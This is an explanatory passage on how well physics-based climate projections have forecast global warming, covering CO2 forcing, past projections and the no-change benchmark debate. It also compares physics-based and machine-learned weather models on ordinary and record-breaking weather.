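*Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (2024) attributes the logarithmic effect of CO2 to the way the gas absorbs infrared. CO2 absorbs most strongly at one frequency, and its absorption falls off exponentially on either side. Near that frequency it already blocks almost all infrared, so adding more CO2 mainly widens the band of blocked frequencies. Each doubling widens the band by the same amount.

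The constant 5.35 came from detailed calculations of how radiation passes through the atmosphere, which did not use past temperatures. It replaced a value that had made the forcing too large, cutting the IPCC's estimate by 15%. Etminan (2016) later found the formula accurate to within 1% for the rise in CO2 from 1750 to 2011, but about 10% too low at 2,000 parts per million, more than four times today's level.

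The next step converts forcing into warming:

warming = forcing ÷ r

where r is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree it warms. If nothing changes except the temperature, r is about 3.3, so each watt of forcing causes 0.30°C of warming and doubled CO2 causes 1.1°C. Even *Limits on CO2 Climate Forcing from Recent Temperature Data of Earth* (2008), which argues that the climate is not very sensitive to CO2, uses this figure. With the IPCC's latest value for the forcing, 3.93 watts, the answer is 1.2°C.

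But other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. These feedbacks reduce r, because they offset part of the extra heat loss. In the IPCC's 2021 report, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues) gives 3°C as the best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled CO2. That corresponds to an r of about 1.3.

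### Arrhenius, Manabe and the stratosphere

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius made the first full version of this calculation by hand in 1896, to try to explain the ice ages. He had no record of warming from burning coal to extrapolate. He included water vapour, and he correctly found that the temperature rises by roughly equal steps each time CO2 is multiplied by the same factor. His figure for a doubling was 5 to 6°C, about twice today's best estimate, because the measurements of infrared absorption available to him were crude.

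Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a much better calculation in 1967. *Perspectives on the importance of complex systems in understanding our climate* (2022), an article on the Nobel Prize that Manabe shared, describes their model as a single vertical column of air. In the model, heat moved upwards both by radiation and by convection, the rising of air warmed by the ground.

Manabe and Wetherald ran the model with 150, 300 and 600 parts per million of CO2. With a fixed amount of water vapour, doubling CO2 warmed the surface by 1.3°C, according to *Vertical Temperature Profiles at Maximum Entropy Production* (2013). When water vapour increased to keep relative humidity constant, the warming rose to about 2.4°C. *Dependence of Earth's Thermal Radiation on Five Most Abundant Greenhouse Gases* (2020) notes that they later lowered their estimate by about 20% after adopting a better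 treatment of radiation.

The model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, would cool. CO2 mainly helps the thin air there lose heat to space, so more CO2 makes it colder. In later column models, doubling CO2 cools the stratosphere by as much as 10°C. Satellites and weather balloons have since recorded stratospheric cooling, though ozone loss caused part of it.

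Someone who extended the surface warming trend would have had no reason to expect cooling higher up. The prediction also helps identify the cause of the warming, because a brighter Sun would have warmed both layers.

### Broecker's ice core

In 1975 the American geochemist Wallace Broecker asked in the journal *Science* whether the world was on the brink of a pronounced global warming. Scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the recent trend would have meant forecasting further cooling. Broecker combined the physics of CO2 with natural cycles he extrapolated from a Greenland ice core. He thought these cycles had been hiding the warming from CO2 and would soon reverse and add to it.

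Broecker's hybrid model has a skill of 0.85 out of a possible 1 against the temperatures of 1975 to 2010. That score doesn't show that both parts of the model were sound. Its temperature cycle came from ice at one site in Greenland, which is weak evidence of a cycle in the temperature of the whole planet. In 2017 Broecker published a look back at his forecast, titled *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*.

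### Seventeen projections

Broecker's forecast is one of 17 projections that Hausfather, Drake and colleagues scored in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and future CO2, and found 11 papers with 14 projections. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports (1990, 1995 and 2001). They scored each projection from its publication until 2017 or until it ended, whichever came first. They left a 2007 projection out of the main count because a decade was too short to judge it.

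Ten of the 17 forecasts were consistent with the warming that followed, meaning that the 95% range for the difference between forecast and outcome included zero. Four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

Hausfather and colleagues calculated skill scores by comparing each projection's error in the warming trend with that of a forecast of no change. The average score was 0.69. Every projection did better than the no-change forecast, as did the lower end of every projection's uncertainty range, though in one case only narrowly.

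The table shows some of the projections, including Broecker's and early ones by the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, by S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider of NASA, and by the British meteorologist John Sawyer. Two are by teams under James Hansen, also of NASA. The last column gives the projections' scores for warming per unit of forcing, a measure that removes most of the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions.

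| Projection | Years scored | Skill: warming over time | Skill: warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
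| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all projections | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The projections from the 1970s are the best evidence for the physics, because the forecasters had seen little warming that they could extrapolate. By the 1990s the world had been warming for two decades, and a forecaster who extended that trend would also have beaten a forecast of no change. Hausfather and colleagues did not test the projections against such a trend. The 17 projections are also not independent, since three come from Hansen's 1988 paper and two from his 1981 paper.

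### Physics does not predict emissions

A climate model calculates temperature from forcing. It can't predict how much coal people will burn or whether governments will ban a gas, so its projections are conditional on assumptions about such things. Most of the older projections assumed too much CO2, and in some its concentration rose up to twice as fast as it really did, but several from the 1970s left out all other greenhouse gases. In eight of the 17 projections, total forcing grew significantly faster or slower than it did in reality.

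To separate these mistakes from errors in the physics, Hausfather and colleagues used the transient climate response, or TCR. This is the warming reached by the time CO2 has doubled if it rises by 1% a year, which takes 70 years. It is smaller than the eventual warming because the oceans are still absorbing heat, and Forster and colleagues put it at 1.8°C. For any period, the implied TCR is

implied TCR = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

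Suppose a model forecasts 0.3°C of warming from an extra 0.6 watts per square metre of forcing, but forcing rises by only 0.4 watts per square metre and the world warms by 0.2°C. The forecast warming was 50% too high. However, the forecast and the outcome both imply a TCR of 1.85°C, so the model was right about how much the climate warms in response to forcing.

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Mitchell's was one of the exceptions, although it has one of the best scores for warming over time. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, explains that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and his forcing too small, and that the two errors cancelled, much as Le Verrier's did for Neptune. Several other 1970s models had milder offsetting errors, because they ignored both the time oceans take to warm and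 every gas except CO2.

Rasool and Schneider's model was far too insensitive to carbon dioxide, mainly because it mishandled the stratosphere and the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the faults in 1975 and published a more accurate projection with a colleague in 1981.

The third exception is Hansen's 1988 scenario C, for which the method gives a misleadingly high TCR. Forcing hardly rises after 2000 in this scenario, but the temperature keeps rising because the oceans are still responding to earlier forcing. The method therefore divides this warming by a very small change in forcing.

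Hansen's scenario B is the best-known case because he presented it to the US Congress in 1988 and his paper called it perhaps the most plausible of its three scenarios. It forecast about 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, largely because it assumed too much methane and too many of the chlorine-based gases that countries later restricted to protect the ozone layer. Correcting for the forcing error (1.54 / 1.27) leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Wrong inputs therefore account for roughly half of the error, and the rest may well come from the model's physics.

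In the comments under Schmidt's article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objects that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He agrees that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy. But he complains that climate modellers resist checking their forecasts against what happened, and that Schmidt had defended a series of IPCC projections that disagreed with one another. Projections that assumed different emissions can disagree and still all be good conditional forecasts. However, correcting for forcing makes the test easier to pass, because scientists don't know the past forcing precisely and a wide range of models fits within the uncertainty. Schmidt also had an interest in the result, since he was one of the four scientists who scored the projections and he works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's.

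The relevant score depends on the decision. A government considering a cut in emissions needs to know how much warming each path would bring, so the relevant score is 14 out of 17. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs to know what will happen, which requires forecasting emissions too, so 10 out of 17 is closer to the reliability the engineer can expect.

### The case for no change

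Drawing on forecasting research, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) argued in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* that nobody should base policy on a forecasting method until it has proved substantially more accurate than a simple benchmark. They chose no change as the benchmark for global temperature because an 800,000-year Antarctic ice core record shows large, irregular swings with no obvious trend, and the latest value is a sensible forecast for such a series.

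They then tested this benchmark on a British temperature record from 1850 to 2007, using each year's temperature as the forecast for each of the next 100 years. The average error was 0.18°C for forecasts 20 years ahead and 0.24°C for 50 years ahead. They thought these errors were so small that they doubted even a perfect forecast would have practical benefit. The largest of the 10,750 errors was 1.08°C, for a forecast of 1998 based on 1911.

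Finally, they tested the IPCC's projection from the early 1990s, a rise of 0.03°C a year, against the forecast of no change. In the table, a figure below 1 means the IPCC's rate had smaller errors.

| Period and starting point | Thermometers | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 1851–1975, starting from every year in turn | 7.67 | – |
| 1851–1975, starting from 1850 only | 10.1 | – |
| 1992–2008, starting from every year in turn | 0.84 | 0.95 |
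| 1992–2008, starting from 1991 only | 0.98 | 1.82 |

Over 1851–1975, forecasts using the warming rate had errors 7.67 times as large as forecasts of no change. The ratio rose from 1.45 for forecasts one to ten years ahead to 12.6 for those 91 to 100 years ahead. Over 1992–2008, the warming rate did 16% better than no change in the rolling test against thermometer records. Green and colleagues gave this result little weight because the sample was small, the forecasts reached at most 17 years ahead, and the gain on the satellite record averaged about a hundredth of a degree.

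They also rejected the argument that the future would differ from the past because conditions had changed. As a warning against that argument, they cited the bet on metal prices that the economist Julian Simon won against the biologist Paul Ehrlich.

### A warming rate without its cause

The IPCC's forecast of 0.03°C a year was for a world in which greenhouse gases were rising quickly, which they were not in the nineteenth century. Green and colleagues asked readers to suppose that scientists in 1850 had noticed exponential growth in greenhouse gases and forecast warming of 0.03°C a year. But because exponential growth starts slowly, anyone who used the physics in 1850 would have forecast a much lower rate.

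CO2 rose from about 285 parts per million in 1850 to 331 in 1975. The formula gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln(331 ÷ 285), or 0.8 watts per square meter. With a TCR of 1.8°C, this would cause about 0.4°C of warming in 125 years. A rate of 0.03°C a year would give 3.75°C over the same period. The measured rise was roughly 0.3°C. The forcing calculation is a consistency check rather than a true forecast, because scientists used later temperatures to help estimate the TCR. It also leaves out other gases and the cooling effect of air pollution. From 1992 to 2008, forcing from CO2 grew about four times as fast as it had from 1850 to 1975.

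The ratio of 7.67 shows that the IPCC's rate fails when the cause of the warming is missing, as it was in the nineteenth century. The physics implies the same. Over 1992–2008 the cause was present, and the IPCC's rate was more accurate than the no-change forecast in three of the four comparisons, though by small margins.

Schmidt had made a related point two years earlier in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), a sarcastic reply to a previous paper by the same forecasters. He wrote that they had misunderstood how climate models work. Modellers do not derive their projections from past temperatures, he argued, so withholding some of those temperatures is not the right test. He preferred to test the models against the climates of the distant past, which nobody had tuned them to match, and against the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which modellers had predicted.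 Schmidt also claimed that the IPCC's projections had already proved better than a forecast of no change, which was a strong claim because the margin was still narrow a year later.

The no-change benchmark also conflicts with Armstrong and Collopy's own rule, which calls for no-change forecasts only when a trend moves opposite to the direction in which causal forces push it. In 2009 the temperature was rising and greenhouse gases were pushing it up, so the rule would have favoured extending the trend. Green and colleagues could reply that they doubted the cause, since they wrote that the ice core showed such trends arising naturally and then reversing, and that measurement errors might explain part of the warming. But that would make the disagreement one about physics, which the errors of past no-change forecasts couldn't settle.

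### Within half a degree of 2008

Green and colleagues ended with their own forecast that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. The year 2008 was about 0.8°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, which climate scientists use as the pre-industrial level. The forecast therefore fails if any year is more than about 1.3°C above that level.

It held until 2022, though 2016 and 2020 came close to the limit. The next three years all exceeded the limit. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, puts the average temperature for 2023 to 2025 at 1.48°C above pre-industrial levels. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) gives 1.43°C for 2025 alone.

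| Period | Above 1850–1900 | Above 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of the forecast | 1.3°C | 0.5°C |
| 2023–2025, average | 1.48°C | 0.7°C |
| 2025 | 1.43°C | 0.6°C |
| 2026, projected in November | 1.52°C | 0.7°C |
| 2027, projected in November | 1.7°C | 0.9°C |

The last two rows come from Zeke Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026). The figure for 2026 may be too low because it predates November. The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) reports that the month was 2.05°C above the pre-industrial average, the first to exceed 2°C, with help from a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific. But the forecast would already have failed without this El Niño. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) quotes the European climate service Copernicus on the outcome for the year.

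The years 2008 and 2025 can be compared fairly because both had periods of La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño. The IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year, applied from 2008, gives 1.31°C for 2025, which is 0.12°C too low. The no-change forecast is about 0.63°C too low, an error five times as large. The comparison makes the IPCC's rate look somewhat more accurate than it was, because recent years have been warmer than most models projected.

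Green and colleagues were still right to ask for a benchmark. Over 17 years, warming of about 0.2°C a decade is not much larger than year-to-year variation, so a correct theory of warming could barely beat a forecast of no change by 2008. Hausfather and colleagues noted in 2020 that climate scientists had published little about how their old projections had turned out, and when they scored those projections, they measured skill against the same no-change forecast. Green and colleagues went wrong when they treated this minimum standard as a forecast for the century, because the ice core contained no example of people doubling the CO2 in the air within a few lifetimes.

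### Where climate models are weak

The largest weakness is the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) reports that an early estimate from just two models put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Decades of research have narrowed the likely range only to 2.5–4°C.

The arithmetic of feedbacks makes it hard to predict warming more precisely. Forster and colleagues estimate r at 1.16 from studies of individual processes, with a range from 0.51 to 1.81. Dividing the forcing of 3.93 watts by these values gives a warming of 3.4°C, with a range from 2.2 to 7.7°C. An error of a given size in r changes the predicted warming far more when r is small, for the same reason that a small error in k mattered so much when Fermi's pile was close to its threshold. Evidence from past climates and the thermometer record makes the highest values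 unlikely, and Forster and colleagues use it to reach a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

Clouds contribute most of the uncertainty. Low clouds reflect sunlight and high ones trap heat, and individual clouds are too small for global models to simulate directly. When modellers corrected some simulated clouds to match satellite images more closely, several of the newest models became more sensitive to CO2, and some of these fit recent warming and past climates less well. As a group, the newest models span a wider range of sensitivities than the evidence supports. The IPCC therefore no longer takes its range of future warming directly from the models, but combines their results with other evidence.

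Models are also less reliable about regions than about the world as a whole, partly because regional errors can cancel in a global average. They have had regional successes, such as the faster warming of the Arctic than the Antarctic, which scientists can now explain. But a 2019 review by Veronika Eyring and colleagues, quoted in a reader's comment on Schmidt's 2019 article, lists errors that many models share. They tend to make the Amazon too dry and land too warm and dry in summer. In the tropical Pacific, they produce two belts of heavy rain where there is only one, north of the equator.

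The third weakness appeared in 2023, when the world was much warmer than scientists had expected. Carbon Brief's *What are the causes of recent record-high global temperatures?* found that four proposed causes together explain most of the unusual warmth in 2024 but only half of it in 2023. Warming also seems to have sped up. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf filtered out the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun, and estimated that the world has warmed by about 0.35°C a decade since 2015, compared with about 0.2°C before, according to Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026).

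The Earth has been reflecting less sunlight. Helge Goessling and his colleagues calculated that 2023 would have been about 0.23°C cooler without the loss of reflectivity since December 2020, SciTechDaily reports. Melting polar ice and snow account for only about 15% of the recent decline, and a shortage of low clouds appears to have caused much of the rest.

Scientists disagree about why the clouds have thinned, and the answer affects forecasts for the rest of the century. One possible cause is a fall in aerosols, the particles released by burning coal and oil. Aerosols reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so removing them ends a cooling effect that had offset some of the warming. Researchers at the University of Reading consider the clean-up in China and East Asia a key reason for the faster warming since about 2010. Rules for cleaner shipping fuel came in 2020, too late to explain all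 of it. If aerosols are the main cause, an input to the models changed, and the extra warming should stop once the air is clean.

Another possible explanation is that clouds are thinning because the world is warmer. In that case, r is smaller than most scientists thought, and each future tonne of CO2 will cause more warming. Natural variation in the oceans may also have contributed. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Evidence uncertainty and questions around record warm years 2023 2024* concludes that nobody has yet established how much each cause contributed, but that very low estimates of sensitivity now look unlikely.

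Past temperatures can't easily separate these explanations, because strong aerosol cooling with a high sensitivity gives much the same history as weak cooling with a low one. Forster and colleagues put the total human forcing from 1750 to 2019 at 2.72 watts per square metre, with a range from 1.96 to 3.48, and aerosols are the main reason the range is so wide. The world had warmed by about 1.1°C by the 2010s. Given that warming, the high end of the forcing range implies a TCR of 1.2°C and the low end implies 2.2°C.

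Hansen argues in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* that the IPCC has underestimated both the cooling from aerosols and the climate's sensitivity. He used this view to forecast that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. In early November, Hausfather put the chance of a record at 67% on average across six temperature datasets, with a range from under 20% to 97%. A record would be weak support for Hansen's view of sensitivity, since an El Niño this strong could produce one even if the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity is right.

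## Do physics-based or pattern-learning models forecast weather better?

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, while climate scientists waited decades to check their projections. Since about 2022, two kinds of model have been forecasting the weather for the same days. Numerical models calculate the weather from the laws of physics. Learned models, often called AI weather models, use patterns found in decades of past weather. The learned models now forecast ordinary weather better, but researchers disagree about which kind better forecasts record-breaking weather.

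### Stepping the equations forward

A numerical model divides the atmosphere into a grid and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of every cell. The usual standard of comparison is HRES, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its cells are about 9 kilometres wide and stacked in 137 layers.

The model uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to work out how each cell will change over the next few minutes. For wind blowing in one direction, a simplified equation for temperature is

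change per hour = wind speed × rise in temperature per kilometre upwind + heating

Suppose a wind of 36 kilometres an hour blows from the south, where the air gets 1°C warmer every 100 kilometres. The wind warms the cell by 36 × 0.01 = 0.36°C an hour, or 0.06°C in a ten-minute step. The model updates every cell in this way, then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the tenth day.

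To get a starting state, forecasters adjust a recent short forecast to fit the latest observations. They also need approximate formulas, partly tuned to past data, for anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a single cloud. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, reports that better observations, computers and formulas have extended useful forecasts by about a day per decade.

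### Learning from past weather maps

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a flexible formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the method as

weather at time t + Δt = N(weather at time t)

where N is the network and the step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Developers train the network on about 40 years of global weather maps. They give it one map, compare its output with the next map, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, often measured as the average squared error. To forecast further ahead, they feed each output back in as the next input. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes six-hour steps, so a ten-day forecast uses the network 40 times.

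The network depends on physics even though nobody gives it any physical laws. The maps come mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting one of its physics models to old observations. Most learned models also need a starting state from a numerical forecasting system. The comparison therefore tests two ways of predicting how the weather changes from a given state, and doesn't show that forecasters could do without physics.

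### Scores on ordinary weather

Researchers compare models on many targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same day, and the share that predict an outcome is the forecast probability of that outcome.

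This success was unexpected. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting weather from past data would take about 10³⁰ years of records. They argue that the learned models do well partly because their training data leave out fine detail. In a numerical model, errors in small features grow quickly and spread to larger ones. A network trained only on coarse maps can learn how small features usually affect large ones without simulating the small ones, which avoids much of this error growth.

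They tested the idea on a set of equations that links 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given the full data. They found a similar contrast in Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0 days. The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times as often and each run adds some error.

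### Record heat, cold and wind

Rare events hardly affect a forecast score averaged over the whole globe and every day, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) scored records separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a record wherever a value in 2018 or 2020 was more extreme than any for that place and calendar month in 1979–2017, the period that supplied most of the training data. For 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though a single heatwave could produce many records.

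Over all days, the learned models mostly beat HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another learned model, FuXi, at nearly every lead time. The ranking was the same in both years and for the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that run on real-time data.

The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models being unable to extrapolate beyond the range of their training data, and point out that physical equations have no such cap.

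However, a local monthly record doesn't always involve conditions that are new to the model. Weather that breaks a town's record for March might be normal there in May, or further south in March. Researchers get a cleaner test by removing a whole type of event from the training data.

### Training without the strongest storms

The simplest such test uses three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a crude model of rising and sinking air:

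dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The three values never settle, but they stay on a butterfly-shaped surface. Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Sebastian Scher and Gabriele Messori trained a neural network on data from this system. With data from the whole surface, the network reproduced it almost perfectly. When they removed a region from the training data, the network forecast very badly there. Anyone with the three equations could have forecast that region as well as any other, because the same equations apply everywhere.

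Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did something similar with real weather. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, after deleting every map that showed pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this cut-off removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

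The model's forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that was already strong, the model predicted that it would weaken. Another version, trained on the same amount of data but with the strong storms included, forecast them fairly well, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. Both versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, so a forecaster who looked only at the usual scores would not have noticed the problem.

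Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model after removing strong tropical cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure were in the training data throughout, but they didn't help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour.

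### Dubai's record rainfall

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport had 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how learned models had forecast the storm. Averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide, the rain peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest such figure in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, both predicted more than 50 millimetres. Eight days ahead, GraphCast predicted more than 40 millimetres.

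The researchers found that the training data included many storms of the same type as Dubai's, with as much rain or more, elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north. They call learning from such cases translocation. It resembles forecasting the cost of a city's first railway from railways in other cities, and works when the same causes operate in both places. The researchers found no sign that the models had instead extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. The evidence is less direct than for the cyclones, because retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms from other regions would have cost too much.

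FuXi also had such storms in its training data, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 millimetres. The Dubai storm shows that learned models can forecast rainfall that breaks a local record, but not that they are better than physics models, since ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

Learned models did beat numerical ones on the timing of another record event, a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 and lowered the temperature by more than 34°C in 12 hours in places. Messori and colleagues report that in forecasts made three to four days ahead, the numerical models moved the front too slowly and the learned models predicted its arrival better. But the learned models smoothed out the sudden drop in temperature. Russ Schumacher and colleagues suggest that the learned models had picked up the typical speed of fronts from past data. The café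 owner's records of earlier cups had the same advantage over Newton's law of cooling.

This advantage depends on the event being typical in the respect being forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than numerical models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse than they did on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

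### Misses and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their main test scores forecasts only when a record occurred, so it doesn't penalize false alarms. A follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counted both missed records and false alarms for 2022. The table converts the follow-up's rates for heat into numbers per 1,000 records that occurred, pooling forecasts from one to ten days ahead. Aurora is a learned model from Microsoft.

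| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, but about two thirds of its record forecasts were false alarms. Scoring only the days with records gave the same ranking as before. HRES did much worse than all three learned models at longer lead times on a score that also counted false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

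Which model is better depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a city spends C on protection whenever a model predicts a record, and this prevents a loss of L if the record comes. Over 1,000 records, acting on HRES's forecasts would save 531L and cost 1,521C, while acting on Aurora's would save 268L and cost 380C. HRES is therefore the better choice when protection costs less than about 23% of the loss it would prevent.

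Learned models predict few records partly because of how developers train them. Suppose a town's record is 38°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 40°C and a 70% chance of reaching 35°C. A model trained to minimise average squared error would forecast the mean, 36.5°C, which is below the record, even if it had the odds exactly right. A single run of a physics model gives one possible outcome, so about three runs in ten would predict 40°C.

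This averaging doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. If the town reaches 40°C, the mean forecast is 3.5 degrees off, so its squared error is 12.25. A physics run with the same information would be exactly right 30% of the time and five degrees off otherwise, so its squared error would average 17.5. The physics run can have a lower average squared error on record days only if it has better information or predicts extremes too often, or if the learned model's average is too mild. HRES did predict too many heat records, about 1.5 times as many as occurred. But it predicted about the right number of cold and wind records and still generally had the smallest errors on them. Part of the original result therefore probably reflects a real weakness in the learned models.

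The learned forecasts may still contain useful warnings of extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities based on what had happened after similar forecasts. This corrects any consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. GraphCast and FuXi then did better than HRES on extremes in most comparisons, including at record thresholds. However, the conversion used outcomes from the test year, which a forecaster would not have in advance.

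### Comparing ensembles

Comparing ensembles is fairer because both kinds of model then produce probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares 2022 heat forecasts from ECMWF's physics ensemble with those from GenCast and FGN, a newer DeepMind model. Both learned ensembles scored better on record heat at every lead time from 12 hours to five days.

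| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed ÷ records expected from the forecasts, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any of the 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier had predicted, while the learned ensembles assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

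Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics ensemble's average and spread using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction removed most of the misses, so the original forecasts had been too close together and often too cool. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and it still scored below the learned ensembles overall.

The size of the learned models' lead depends on what counts as the true temperature. The main test used ECMWF's operational analysis, to which developers had adjusted both learned models. Results against ERA5 were mixed. At 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles still led, but by less. There, 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast from the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

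Wind is harder for the learned ensembles. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN predicted storm position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, and the physics ensemble came closer.

Messori and colleagues similarly conclude that learned models are better at forecasting cyclone tracks and numerical models are better at forecasting intensity. They also conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better, but only a handful of the 73 papers they reviewed examined records, and almost all such tests used models that give a single forecast. They warn that there are few independent tests of learned ensembles. Their search covered only journal articles, so it did not include the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, which fills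 part of that gap.

The best evidence now favours learned ensembles for forecasting record heat and physics-based models for peak winds. Physics-based models are also the safer choice for an event unlike any in the training data, though researchers have not yet repeated the experiment of removing strong storms from the training data with the newest learned ensembles.

### Combining the two

Forecasters can combine the two methods. The corrected physics ensemble was a simple hybrid, and Messori and colleagues found that hybrids consistently improve on the numerical forecasts they start from. For the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, researchers used machine learning to correct HRES forecasts in the mountains, which reduced temperature errors by 48% and wind-speed errors by 29%.

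Other hybrids take the large-scale weather from a learned model and use a numerical model to work out the local detail. After the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers tested a regional physics model that needs another model to supply the weather at its edges. It gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain three days ahead when paired with an American numerical model, and 8.5 days ahead when paired with Pangu-Weather. Canadian researchers steered the large-scale weather in their numerical model towards GraphCast's forecasts, which made the model more accurate and preserved its fine detail.

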